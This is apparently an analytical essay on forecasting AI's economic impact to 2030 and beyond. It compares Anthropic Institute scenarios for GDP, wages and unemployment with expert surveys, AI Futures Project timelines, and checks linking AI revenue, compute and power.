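The second term is the work that moves from people to capital, freeing them for other tasks. The third is negative because tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5. The last is the drag from a higher rental price of capital, *r*. In the substantial scenario, three quarters of AI use replaces workers, one new task appears for every four automated, and *r* rises by 4.6 per cent. The terms sum to about 0.086 (0.054 + 0.068 − 0.020 − 0.015). In the full model, which also accounts for people between jobs, GDP is 8.3 per cent above its level without AI.

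Innovation adds very little by 2030. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI helps research only by making the economy larger. Even in the most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent higher. Korinek and colleagues call the innovation effects a likely lower bound because their model leaves out important feedback between research and automation. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises another growth model for treating AI ideas like any other ideas, which rules out AI that improves itself. In the Anthropic Institute's model, such self-improvement can enter only through the assumed path of *a*.

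The model simulates the labour market month by month. When firms automate cognitive work, the wage that would keep every cognitive worker employed falls. The actual wage moves only halfway to that level in a year, so firms lay people off. These workers can look for non-cognitive work, but in normal times their search there counts for only 17 per cent as much as their search for cognitive work. This figure comes from US survey data, in which about one in seven people who find a job switch between the two groups. The harsher scenarios lower the figure to 8 and 4 per cent, partly because unemployed managers and professionals rarely leave cognitive work.

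### Three scenarios for 2030

The table gives the main inputs and results. Growth is for the twelve months before the start of 2030. The rows for GDP and wages compare each scenario with an economy without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (*m*) | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks (*d*) | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks AI performs (*m* × *d*) | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
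| Productivity gain where people use AI | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces a worker (ψ) | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task (ρ) | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP** | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth** | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labour's share of income** | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Unemployment** | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
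| Cognitive wages | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 per cent of tasks and growth is about 15 per cent, not far below the 20 per cent that growth can reach in GATE when AI can do a similar share of tasks.

Almost all the extra income in the extreme scenario goes to owners of capital. Capital income is 81 per cent higher than without AI, while total labour income is only 0.5 per cent higher, because gains outside cognitive work offset the losses within it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off.

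Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends mostly on how fast wages adjust, and there is little agreement on that speed. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, cognitive pay is 42 per cent lower than without AI, but overall unemployment is only 3.1 per cent. If just a tenth of the wage gap closes each year, cognitive pay is 3 per cent higher and unemployment reaches 15.2 per cent. GDP is about 30 to 37 per cent higher in all these cases, so the model's estimates of unemployment are much less certain than its estimates of output.

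The supply of capital matters more for GDP. By default, the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its rental price. In the extreme scenario, this makes the stock 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so the country has to add capital worth almost two years of the no-AI economy's output in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues concede that saving at historical rates would supply less, but they expect much of the new capital to be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. The scenario's 32 per cent rise in GDP depends on this investment boom as well as on very capable AI. If the stock grows by only 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the rental price, GDP is 21 per cent higher, and the average wage falls 9 per cent below its no-AI level instead of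 rising 10 per cent above it.

The model also leaves out demand. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that people who lose their income buy less, which would normally cause further economic damage. The paper acknowledges this omission. Weaker demand would matter little in the modest scenario but could lower GDP considerably in the extreme one, where total wages in cognitive occupations fall by 31 per cent.

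Anthropic sells the technology whose effects these scenarios describe, and its own data on the use of its Claude models supply the starting value of *m*, so the inputs are worth checking. The paper lists each one with its source. It attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, so "substantial" is not a central forecast and readers can't average the three. People have used the numbers more loosely in public. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, a figure from the extreme scenario. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* says explicitly that this is not a prediction.

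### From what AI can do to what people use it for

AI has no economic effect if nobody uses it, however capable it becomes, as Korinek told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). His model has separate variables for capability (*m*) and use (*d*), and output depends on their product. The next table combines every assumed level of capability with every assumed level of use.

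| Share of tasks AI performs | *d* = 20% | *d* = 40% | *d* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 20% | **4%** | 8% | 12% |
| *m* = 30% | 6% | **12%** | 18% |
| *m* = 50% | 10% | 20% | **30%** |

In the three scenarios, shown in bold, AI's reach and people's use of it rise together. If AI had the reach of the extreme scenario but people used it as little as in the modest one, it would perform 10 per cent of tasks, less than in the substantial scenario. In the paper's extreme scenario, AI could affect 80 per cent of cognitive work but performs slightly under half of it. Financial Express overstates this when it says that AI takes over most knowledge-based tasks in that scenario.

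Korinek and colleagues put *d* at 10 per cent in mid-2026. Census surveys found that 18 per cent of US firms used AI in late 2025, but most of these firms used it for few tasks. From there, use follows an S-shaped curve:

$$d_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,(t-t_d)}}$$

Here $t_d$ is the date at which use reaches half, and κ is the speed of adoption. The scenarios' values for 2030 imply that use takes 19 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent in the modest scenario, almost nine in the substantial one and six in the extreme one.

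Earlier technologies spread more slowly than the two faster curves. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Factories had to replace their machinery to benefit, whereas an office can start using a language model in an afternoon. But access is only the start of adoption, and the firm may also have to reorganise the work, connect the model to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

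The extreme scenario requires faster adoption than its adoption curve suggests, because its figure of 60 per cent is an average over all the tasks AI affects, including those it could not do until 2029. If people instead started by using AI for 10 per cent of the work on each new task and then followed the same six-year curve, AI would perform about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks by the start of 2030 instead of 30 per cent, and the gain in GDP would be roughly two fifths smaller. Faster progress in capability increases the effect of this delay, because more of the tasks AI can do are new.

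Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market by mid-2026. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. This is consistent with both the modest and the extreme scenarios, because the three paths barely differ before 2028.

### What the public and the specialists expect

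Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product. 52 per cent expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39 per cent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, though 40 per cent said it never would.

The median respondent expected AI to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional by 2030, and expected people to use it for 40 per cent of what it could do. The median respondent also expected that AI would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, that about half of its use would replace workers, and that someone who lost a job to AI would need roughly eight months to find work in a new occupation. Respondents disagreed widely about the time saved, with about 30 per cent expecting none and 49 per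 cent expecting AI to cut the time by at least half.

The researchers estimated GDP by feeding each person's survey answers into the model; respondents did not forecast it themselves. The model gave a median GDP gain of 8.6 per cent by 2030, growth of 5.3 per cent and unemployment of 4.6 per cent. These results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five groups of questions, about 30 per cent of the sample. The middle half of the estimated GDP gains ranged from 3 to 19 per cent.

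People who forecast growth directly give much lower figures. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median member of the public expected 2.5 per cent a year. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people do not combine their views on AI the way the model does. They may not have thought through what they expect of AI, or they may sense obstacles that the five questions did not cover.

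Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026 with 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents assigned probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast the economy under each. The economists gave rapid progress a 14 per cent probability. AI specialists and the public leaned somewhat more towards rapid progress, while the forecasters leaned towards slower development.

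In these forecasts, slow AI progress adds essentially nothing to growth, and moderate progress adds 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Under rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the economists' longer-run forecasts for rapid progress. By 2050 they expect growth of only 3.5 per cent, but also about 10 million fewer jobs and the richest tenth of the population holding 80 per cent of all wealth.

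*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* finds that respondents disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast it would arrive. Differences over speed have little effect on their growth forecasts. As a rough calculation, if rapid progress means growth of 4 per cent instead of 2.5, doubling its probability from 14 to 28 per cent raises expected growth by only 0.2 points.

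The AI in this rapid scenario is at least as capable as the AI in the Anthropic Institute's extreme one, since it also surpasses people at many physical tasks. Yet forecast growth is about 4 per cent in the rapid scenario and 15 per cent in the extreme one. The 15 per cent figure is for a single year near the steepest part of the curve, but growth in the extreme scenario still averages about 10 per cent from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. Most of the remaining difference must come from assumptions about adoption, new capital and how easily displaced workers find other work.

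### Is 4 to 5 per cent a better baseline?

People who work in AI often predict much faster growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 per cent or more. In a September 2026 essay, the economists Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years and propose 4 to 5 per cent a year as a better baseline, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

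Even this lower figure requires substantial use of AI in the Anthropic Institute's model. If the economy takes ten years instead of three and a half to get the whole 32 per cent gain of the extreme scenario, growth averages 4.9 per cent a year. If it takes fifteen years, growth averages 3.9 per cent. A baseline of 4 to 5 per cent is therefore compatible with AI performing almost half of today's cognitive work by the late 2030s.

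Double-digit growth over the same period would require far more. If people used AI for all cognitive work and the extreme scenario's other settings stayed the same, GDP would be about 2.35 times its no-AI level once displaced workers had found new jobs. Growth would average 11 per cent a year if this took ten years, and 8 per cent if it took fifteen. The share of workers in cognitive occupations would fall from six in ten today to about one in ten. Most of the workforce would have to change occupation within a decade, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely cognitive workers now leave their field.

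A shorter period of rapid growth is easier to imagine. After the extreme scenario ends, growth of 15 per cent could continue for about four more years before AI had taken over all cognitive work. Sustaining it after that would require robots, a much larger gain on each task or faster research, none of which the calculation includes.

Advocates of faster growth emphasise these forces. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find none decisive. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu adds that growth has accelerated on this scale before, after the invention of farming and in the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones.

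Catch-up growth shows that an economy can build factories, roads and homes at that speed, but the countries catching up were mostly copying technologies and ways of organising work that richer countries had already tested. Firms adopting AI have fewer examples to follow, and working out how to use it is a large part of the delay. The historical accelerations took generations, so they make a much higher growth rate believable in the long run but provide little evidence about the next ten years.

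If AI mainly affects cognitive work, average annual growth of 4 to 5 per cent is the more defensible starting point for a period of 10 to 15 years. That is already higher than most of the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect without rapid AI progress. It is harder to justify calling double-digit growth "extremely unlikely" in a single year than as an average over the whole period, because a few years of fast adoption would be enough to produce one such year.

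### Using a compute projection to supply the path

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by taking *m* from a projection of effective compute and keeping the rest of the assumed-path model. In mid-2026, *m* starts at 14 per cent of all tasks, or 22 per cent of cognitive work. Suppose, as in GATE's automation function, that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings another 15 percentage points of cognitive work within reach. The table shows how fast effective compute would have to grow to match each scenario.

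| Scenario | Cognitive work within AI's reach in 2030 | Increase in effective compute from mid-2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 32% | 4x | 1.5x |
| Substantial | 48% | 50x | 3.1x |
| Extreme | 80% | 7,000x | 13x |

Growth of 15x a year, the rate in the earlier examples, is slightly more than the extreme scenario requires. With Davidson's narrower gap of 10,000x, growth of 6.7x a year would be enough. If capability follows compute in this way, the scenario's unusual assumptions are those about adoption, investment and the complete lack of new human tasks, rather than the one about AI's reach.

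The comparison has the same weaknesses as the automation function. GATE's own curve is still flat at today's level of compute, so applying its slope from mid-2026 is generous. The starting value also counts only tasks for which people already use Claude to a significant extent, so AI may be able to do considerably more. The forecaster can enter the resulting *m* and a separate estimate of adoption in the online tool that accompanies Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

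Compute is a poorer guide to *a*. The extreme scenario's gain of 0.8 means AI does a task for about 45 per cent of what a person would cost. At GATE's prices, the chips for one digital worker cost about $32 for a task of medium difficulty and $1 million for the hardest, so chip costs alone would put the gain far above 0.8 on some tasks and below zero on others. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* warns that the computing cost of AI that could replace workers is highly uncertain, and that demand could push up chip prices. Until firms report what they spend on computing, supervision and corrections for each finished task, field trials are a better source for *a* than compute.

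Leaving out the feedback from output to compute makes little difference by 2030 if AI's share of spending stays the same. An economy 32 per cent larger would buy about 32 per cent more compute, and effective compute growing 15x a year increases by that much in five weeks. The feedback matters before 2030 only if investors devote a much larger share of output to AI, or if AI speeds up the research that improves chips and algorithms.

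## Projecting several AI variables together

Forecasts collected one variable at a time can be inconsistent with each other. One forecaster may expect AI to automate programming in 2028, while another expects the economy to grow 2.5 per cent a year. Both forecasts may be reasonable, but if they make different assumptions about investment or regulation, a planner who uses both is preparing for a future that neither forecaster expects. A joint projection avoids this by giving compute, capability scores, time horizons, the speed-up in research, revenue, power and GDP for the same year in the same scenario.

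### Four ways to build one

A causal chain calculates each variable from the ones before it, as *GATE* does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has a much smaller chain. It takes the growth of compute, *C*, and of human research labour, *L*, as given. From these it calculates algorithmic efficiency, *S*, and the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, *f*:

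$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CS-\ln E)}}$$

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly that share rises afterwards. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute, and β determines how much harder further progress becomes. As in *GATE*'s default settings, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do. One run of these equations gives compute, efficiency, automation and research output for every year. In the median run, AI passes 99 per cent of AI research tasks in 2032. The model does not include revenue or GDP, so it covers only part of what a planner needs.

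Another method relates every variable to a single clock variable, such as a capability score, and then forecasts only the clock. Similarly, a paediatrician's growth chart gives a typical height and weight for each age without explaining what causes either. If AI improves more slowly than expected, all the projected dates become later. The method fails when a variable stops following the clock, for example if an electricity shortage limits the number of data centres while algorithms keep improving.

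A hand-written scenario describes one possible future year by year, with numbers. It can include events that are hard to put into equations, such as a government taking over a laboratory. Dean wrote his compute forecast for such a scenario. He says his estimates of chip production and ownership mostly do not depend on it, but his figures for the leading company's revenue and power use assume the scenario's very rapid progress. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. If it contains ten independent details, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent.

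Forecasters can also answer conditional questions. Karger and colleagues, for example, asked them to predict growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. This method needs no equations, and forecasters can take politics and history into account. But seven variables with three levels each have 2,187 combinations, so a survey can ask about only a few. Each forecaster's answers should at least be consistent with each other. If she expects growth of 2.0, 2.2 and 4.0 per cent in the three cases and gives them probabilities of 40, 46 and 14 per cent, her overall expectation has to be about 2.4 per cent.

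### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, combines a causal chain with a clock variable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes the chain, in which more capable AI does more of the research on algorithms, as in Davidson's model. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

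The chain requires an estimate of the effective compute needed to reach an Automated Coder. In the December 2025 version, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizons to a length that seemed sufficient. The estimate depended heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the one before. According to Kwa, changing that parameter alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

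In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the requirement. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other uses the leading company's revenue. They also began to show progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which in their model rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. They estimated that the index was at 161 in August 2026 and rising 15 points a year. Revenue had risen about 10x for every 15 points.

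Kokotajlo's estimates for coding are an uplift of 2x today and 20x for an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so he projects uplift minus one and expects it to double every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19:

$$5\times\log_2 19\approx 21\text{ months}$$

This simple version gives a date in spring 2028. The full model also lets the growth of effective compute change over time.

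The table uses the index to measure time. It starts from Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year at the end of July 2026, as given in Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). The effective compute values use Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, in which 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase.

| Points gained | Date at 15 points a year | Date at 7.5 points a year | Effective compute | Coding uplift | Revenue at 10x per 15 points | Revenue at 6x per 15 points |
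|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 | 1x | 2x | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| 15 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | 10x | 6x | $650 billion | $390 billion |
| 30 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 100x | 29x | $6.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 45 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 | 1,000x | 148x | $65 trillion | $14 trillion |

The last column is closer to what the three forecasters expect. They use 5x to 7x a year as their median for current revenue growth, because past revenue also rose for reasons other than capability. For example, companies can use a larger share of their compute to serve customers, or charge more for it.

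Even this slower growth implies far more revenue than Anthropic is targeting. When coding uplift reaches 20x in spring 2028, the leading company would earn about $1.6 trillion a year. Anthropic's target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Both figures can be right only if a company automates its own coding without earning much more from customers. This could happen if competition pushes prices down, or if the company keeps its best AI for its own research. Otherwise the Automated Coder is likely to come later, or Anthropic's target is far too low.

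Another objection, from a commenter on the August update, is that an AI that makes engineers 20 times faster may still produce nothing without them, so a speed-up alone does not show that a company could do without its engineers. The full model addresses this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That assumption is plausible, but data on assisted engineers cannot confirm it.

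### Trends that history cannot separate

Compute, algorithmic efficiency, capability scores and revenue all grew roughly exponentially over the same few years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the others. For example, if physical compute grew 4x a year, algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year, and a capability score rose 15 points a year, very different explanations would fit the data perfectly.

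| Points from a tenfold rise in compute | Points from a tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency | Past gain per year | Gain per year if compute growth slows to 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 13.9 | 13.9 | 15 | 10.8 |
| 0 | 31.4 | 15 | 15 |

The explanations lead to the same forecast as long as both trends continue. If compute growth slows, the lowest and highest forecasts differ by 37 points after five years. If revenue rises 10x for every 15 points, the corresponding revenue forecasts would differ by a factor of about 300.

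Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects AI development mainly from compute. It argues that the most important new algorithms are those that let developers make use of more compute, and that developers may also need compute to discover them. It accepts that capabilities could improve faster than projected if this is wrong. Comparing model sizes within a family, as Whitfill and colleagues did, is more informative on this question than more years of steady growth, which would not settle it.

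Differences between companies can help in the same way. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly three times its level a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), while Anthropic reports that its own rose more than twelvefold. Both companies had highly capable models, so capability alone cannot explain the difference. Their combined revenue grew between fivefold and sixfold, which supports the forecasters' decision to use less than 10x.

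Overlapping trends also make it easy to count the same progress twice. The index's rise of 15 points a year already includes gains from better algorithms. A forecaster who adds another 7 points a year for a 3x annual gain in algorithmic efficiency will, after three years, overestimate the index by 21 points and revenue by a factor of 27.

The AI Futures Project found a less obvious double count in its own model. It had assumed that recent progress was the same as it would have been with human researchers alone. Suppose that time horizons grew 8x in a year when effective compute grew 12x, but that effective compute would have grown only 10x without AI's help. A forecaster who matches the 8x to the 10x will overestimate how strongly horizons respond to compute. Applying that estimate to the actual 12x growth gives a 9.4x rise in horizons instead of 8x. The forecast therefore counts AI's help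 twice and predicts the Automated Coder too early. The August version of the model corrects this.

### Errors that move together

A joint projection also needs an assumption about whether its errors are related. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 16x, as the sum of growth in spending, chip efficiency and algorithmic efficiency. Each of the three growth rates has a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude. If *r* is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

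$$\sqrt{3\times 0.15^2\times(1+2r)}$$

The next table shows how long it takes to cross Davidson's effective compute gap of four orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes 3.3 years at the central growth rate, and the table's ranges cover growth rates within one standard deviation of that rate.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Growth per year, orders of magnitude | Years to cross the gap |
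|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.26 | 0.94 to 1.46 | 2.7 to 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.83 to 1.57 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| 1 (move together) | 0.45 | 0.75 to 1.65 | 2.4 to 5.3 |

If the three variables move together, the slow end of the range comes a year later, while the fast end comes only about four months earlier. There is good reason to expect them to move together, because an investment boom pays for more chips, more chip research and more experiments on algorithms, and a collapse in investment would reduce all three. A forecaster who treats them as independent will therefore make the range too narrow, especially at the slow end.

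Errors can also cancel each other. If a forecaster knows how fast effective compute grew in the past but not how much of the growth came from algorithms, overestimating the contribution of algorithms means underestimating that of physical compute. The projected total is still right as long as both trends continue, but it becomes wrong once one of them slows.

Kwa draws the main parameters of his model independently. He finds that AI research would be automated after 2036 only if automation is slow and research also runs into steeply diminishing returns. If each condition has a 10 per cent chance, independent draws give a 1 per cent chance of both, but the chance could be as high as 10 per cent if they have a common cause. For example, if research is harder than it looks, that could both slow automation and make returns diminish faster.

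In the AI Futures Project's December model, the forecasters deliberately linked how fast coding ability improves to how fast research taste (skill in choosing and interpreting experiments) improves. In 17 per cent of all simulations, research taste alone would make each doubling of the research speed-up take less than about 70 per cent as long as the previous one. The share rises to 35 per cent among simulations in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027, so an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. There is disagreement, however, about whether this correlation is positive or negative. Kokotajlo is not sure that it is positive, because if AI reaches the milestone later, the world will have many more chips by then and takeoff could be extremely fast.

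In August, the AI Futures Project's three methods of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is some evidence for those dates, but much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be. The methods use the same compute projections, which Halstead notes had not been updated since December, and the same people chose the parameters. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift parameters. If each method had a standard error of 1.5 years and the errors were independent, the average of the three would have a standard error of 0.9 years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would be 1.4 years.

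### Medians from different worlds

Taking the median of every variable separately can describe a world that cannot exist. Here is an example with three equally likely worlds.

| | Growth in physical compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 2x | 10x | 20x |
| World B | 4x | 2x | 8x |
| World C | 6x | 3x | 18x |
| Separate medians | 4x | 3x | 18x |

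None of the worlds has the combination of values in the last row, and those values are inconsistent, because 4 × 3 is 12. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing whole simulations, such as one slow, one typical and one fast run, alongside the range for each variable.

Medians from different forecasters are even harder to combine. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention, whereas surveys usually ask economists what will actually happen. According to Business Today, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after finding that it did not meet safety standards. A GDP forecast should account for such delays, but the AI Futures Project's dates exclude them by design. Putting those dates in the same table as economists' GDP forecasts would make it seem as if automated coding had little effect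 on growth, even though part of the difference would come from the delays.

### Measures that run out or change

Tests stop being useful as AI approaches their maximum score. On a test with 100 questions, one model may get 98 right and another 99. The second made half as many mistakes, but a one-question difference could easily be luck. Progress then seems to stop even if the models are still improving quickly. Time horizons have no maximum score, but researchers have to keep making longer tasks and paying skilled people to complete them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have basically given up measuring them by 2027. Forecasters would then lose the trend when they most needed to know whether it was accelerating.

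Researchers also revise their measures. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a switch to a new version of METR's time horizons. In such cases, part of the change comes from better measurement of past AI, but a reader who sees only the two dates may think AI progress has sped up. A forecaster can prevent this by running the old model with the new data and reporting how much of the change comes from each source.

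"Research speed-up" can mean at least three things: how much faster engineers write code, how much more all researchers get done, or how much faster algorithms improve. These can differ greatly. With the exponents that Kwa considers plausible, 20 times as much research labour makes algorithms improve only 1.3 to 2.9 times as fast if compute stays the same. Entering a 20x coding uplift as a twentyfold acceleration of AI progress will therefore make the projected takeoff far too fast.

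### When revenue reaches the size of the economy

Comparing AI revenue with world output is a simple test of whether a projection is possible. In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's run rate, its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, at almost $70 billion. Together with Anthropic's $65 billion, this made about $135 billion a year. If this total tripled every year, it would equal a world product of $110 trillion in

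$$\frac{\ln(110{,}000/135)}{\ln 3}\approx 6.1\text{ years}$$

The figure of nearly $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue was wrong. Business Today reports that the company's run rate was about $50 billion in September. Investors had applied growth of 70 per cent to an August estimate of $40 billion, but CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* (2026) reports that the growth was measured from the start of July. Growth of 70 per cent to $50 billion implies a run rate of about $29 billion at that point. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that Anthropic's run rate rose to $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later.

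The two companies were therefore earning about $121 billion a year at the end of September. Their third-quarter revenue of $27 billion comes to $108 billion a year, which is lower because sales grew during the quarter. Both totals are inexact because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). They also leave out other AI companies. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89 per cent of the revenue of the 34 startups it covers. If that share still held in September, the 34 startups were earning about $136 billion a year.

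These uncertainties hardly affect the test. If revenue grows 3x a year, it reaches world product in 6.3 years starting from $108 billion and in 6.2 years starting from $121 billion. The growth rate matters much more. Starting from $121 billion, revenue takes 4.2 years at 5x growth a year and 9.8 years at 2x.

Problems would appear long before the end of this period. Revenue that triples every year would pass 1 per cent of today's world product in two years and 10 per cent in four. Even if the world economy grew 30 per cent a year, AI revenue would overtake it in about eight years. Revenue cannot keep growing so much faster than the economy, because customers have to pay the AI companies out of their own sales or income. This limit applies even though revenue differs from GDP, which counts only the value a company adds to what it buys from others.

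In a December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project uses a similar calculation to forecast when AI will be able to do almost everything. If revenue starts at $20 billion and grows 4.1x a year, it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project concedes that every earlier technology sector with such fast growth eventually levelled off, but argues that AI could be an exception because it can in principle do any kind of work. That possibility is a reason to take fast growth seriously for a few more years, but it is weak evidence for a specific date, because the calculation assumes that the growth rate stays constant until AI accounts for most of the economy.

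Revenue may already be growing more slowly. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140 per cent to 47 per cent, according to The Straits Times. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter is still 4.7x a year, well above 3x, but Anthropic's target for 2028 implies growth of only about 1.9x a year from 2026.

Revenue growth could slow even if AI progress doesn't. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's August update point out that competition between similar models could keep revenue low however capable the models become. Revenue could also rise without better AI. One commenter worries about circular financing, in which suppliers fund AI companies that then spend the money on the suppliers' products. A forecaster should therefore project revenue and capability separately and explain any difference between them.

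### Checks a builder can run

Projections of revenue have to be consistent with projections of the compute that produces it. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it was a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), but Khaleej Times reports that its spending on compute in the first half of the year was about four times higher. Revenue per dollar of compute must therefore have roughly tripled. It then fell to $1.70 in the third quarter, by PYMNTS's figures. If it stays there, revenue can grow only as fast as spending on compute.

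At that ratio, the $1.6 trillion of revenue in the earlier projection for 2028 would require more than $900 billion of compute in one year. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, but only about $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. That $70 billion would support about $119 billion of revenue, enough for the run rate to roughly double over the year. Anthropic could grow faster by renting more compute, using it more efficiently or charging more, and a projection with 6x growth has to include at least one of these.

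Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the compute used in the largest training runs will grow 4x to 5x a year, while the world's installed AI chip capacity will grow only 2.3x a year. It estimates that a single run uses about 2.5 per cent of that capacity, so at these rates one run would need every AI chip in the world after five to seven years. The two trends can therefore continue together to 2030, but not through the following decade.

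**Power.** Training compute equals power multiplied by time and by the computation per unit of energy. Epoch AI expects the power demand of frontier AI to grow 2.1x a year. It also projects that, across all AI, chip capacity will grow 2.3x a year and energy use 1.6x, which implies that computation per unit of energy will grow about 1.4x a year. For training compute to grow 4.5x a year, training runs would then have to become about 1.5x longer each year. After four years, a run that now takes three months would take about 15, unless developers got more from each chip in other ways, such as using less precise arithmetic.

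Dean's tables allow a similar check on a scenario. Multiplying each year's new chips by their own power requirement gives about 65 gigawatts for 2027, close to the 62 he lists. His 60 million H100-equivalents produced that year, at $15,000 each, cost $900 billion, compared with his total of $1 trillion for data-centre spending. For 2025, the same calculation gives $275 billion, whereas his total is $400 billion. The difference may come from costs that the price per chip leaves out, but a scenario builder would need to explain it before using the spending figures.

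Forecasters can also check a projection by running it backwards from today and comparing the results with earlier values. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2x in August 2026 and that uplift minus one doubles every five months, which implies an uplift of 1.2x in September 2025. That is close to the median of 1.25x in Anthropic's employee survey for a model released that month. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he used the same surveys to choose his estimates.

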